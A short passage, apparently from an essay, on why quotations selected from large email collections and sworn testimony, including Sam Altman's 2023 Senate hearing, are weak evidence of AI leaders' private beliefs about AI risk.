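Lawyers also choose which documents to publicise. Suppose a worried leader sounds alarmed in 1 percent of messages and an unworried one in 0.3 percent. A message drawn at random is then 3.3 times as likely to sound alarmed if the leader is worried. But if a lawyer searches 1,000 messages, the chance of finding at least one that sounds alarmed is almost 100 percent for the worried leader and 95 percent for the unworried one, a ratio of only about 1.05. A quotation from a large collection of emails is therefore weak evidence of a leader's beliefs unless readers also know how many messages the lawyers searched and what the others said.

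Sworn testimony has the advantage that lying can be a crime. But it is very difficult to prove that someone lied about their private estimate of a probability, and witnesses only have to answer the questions they are asked. When Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence and suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but nobody asked him how likely he thought human extinction was.
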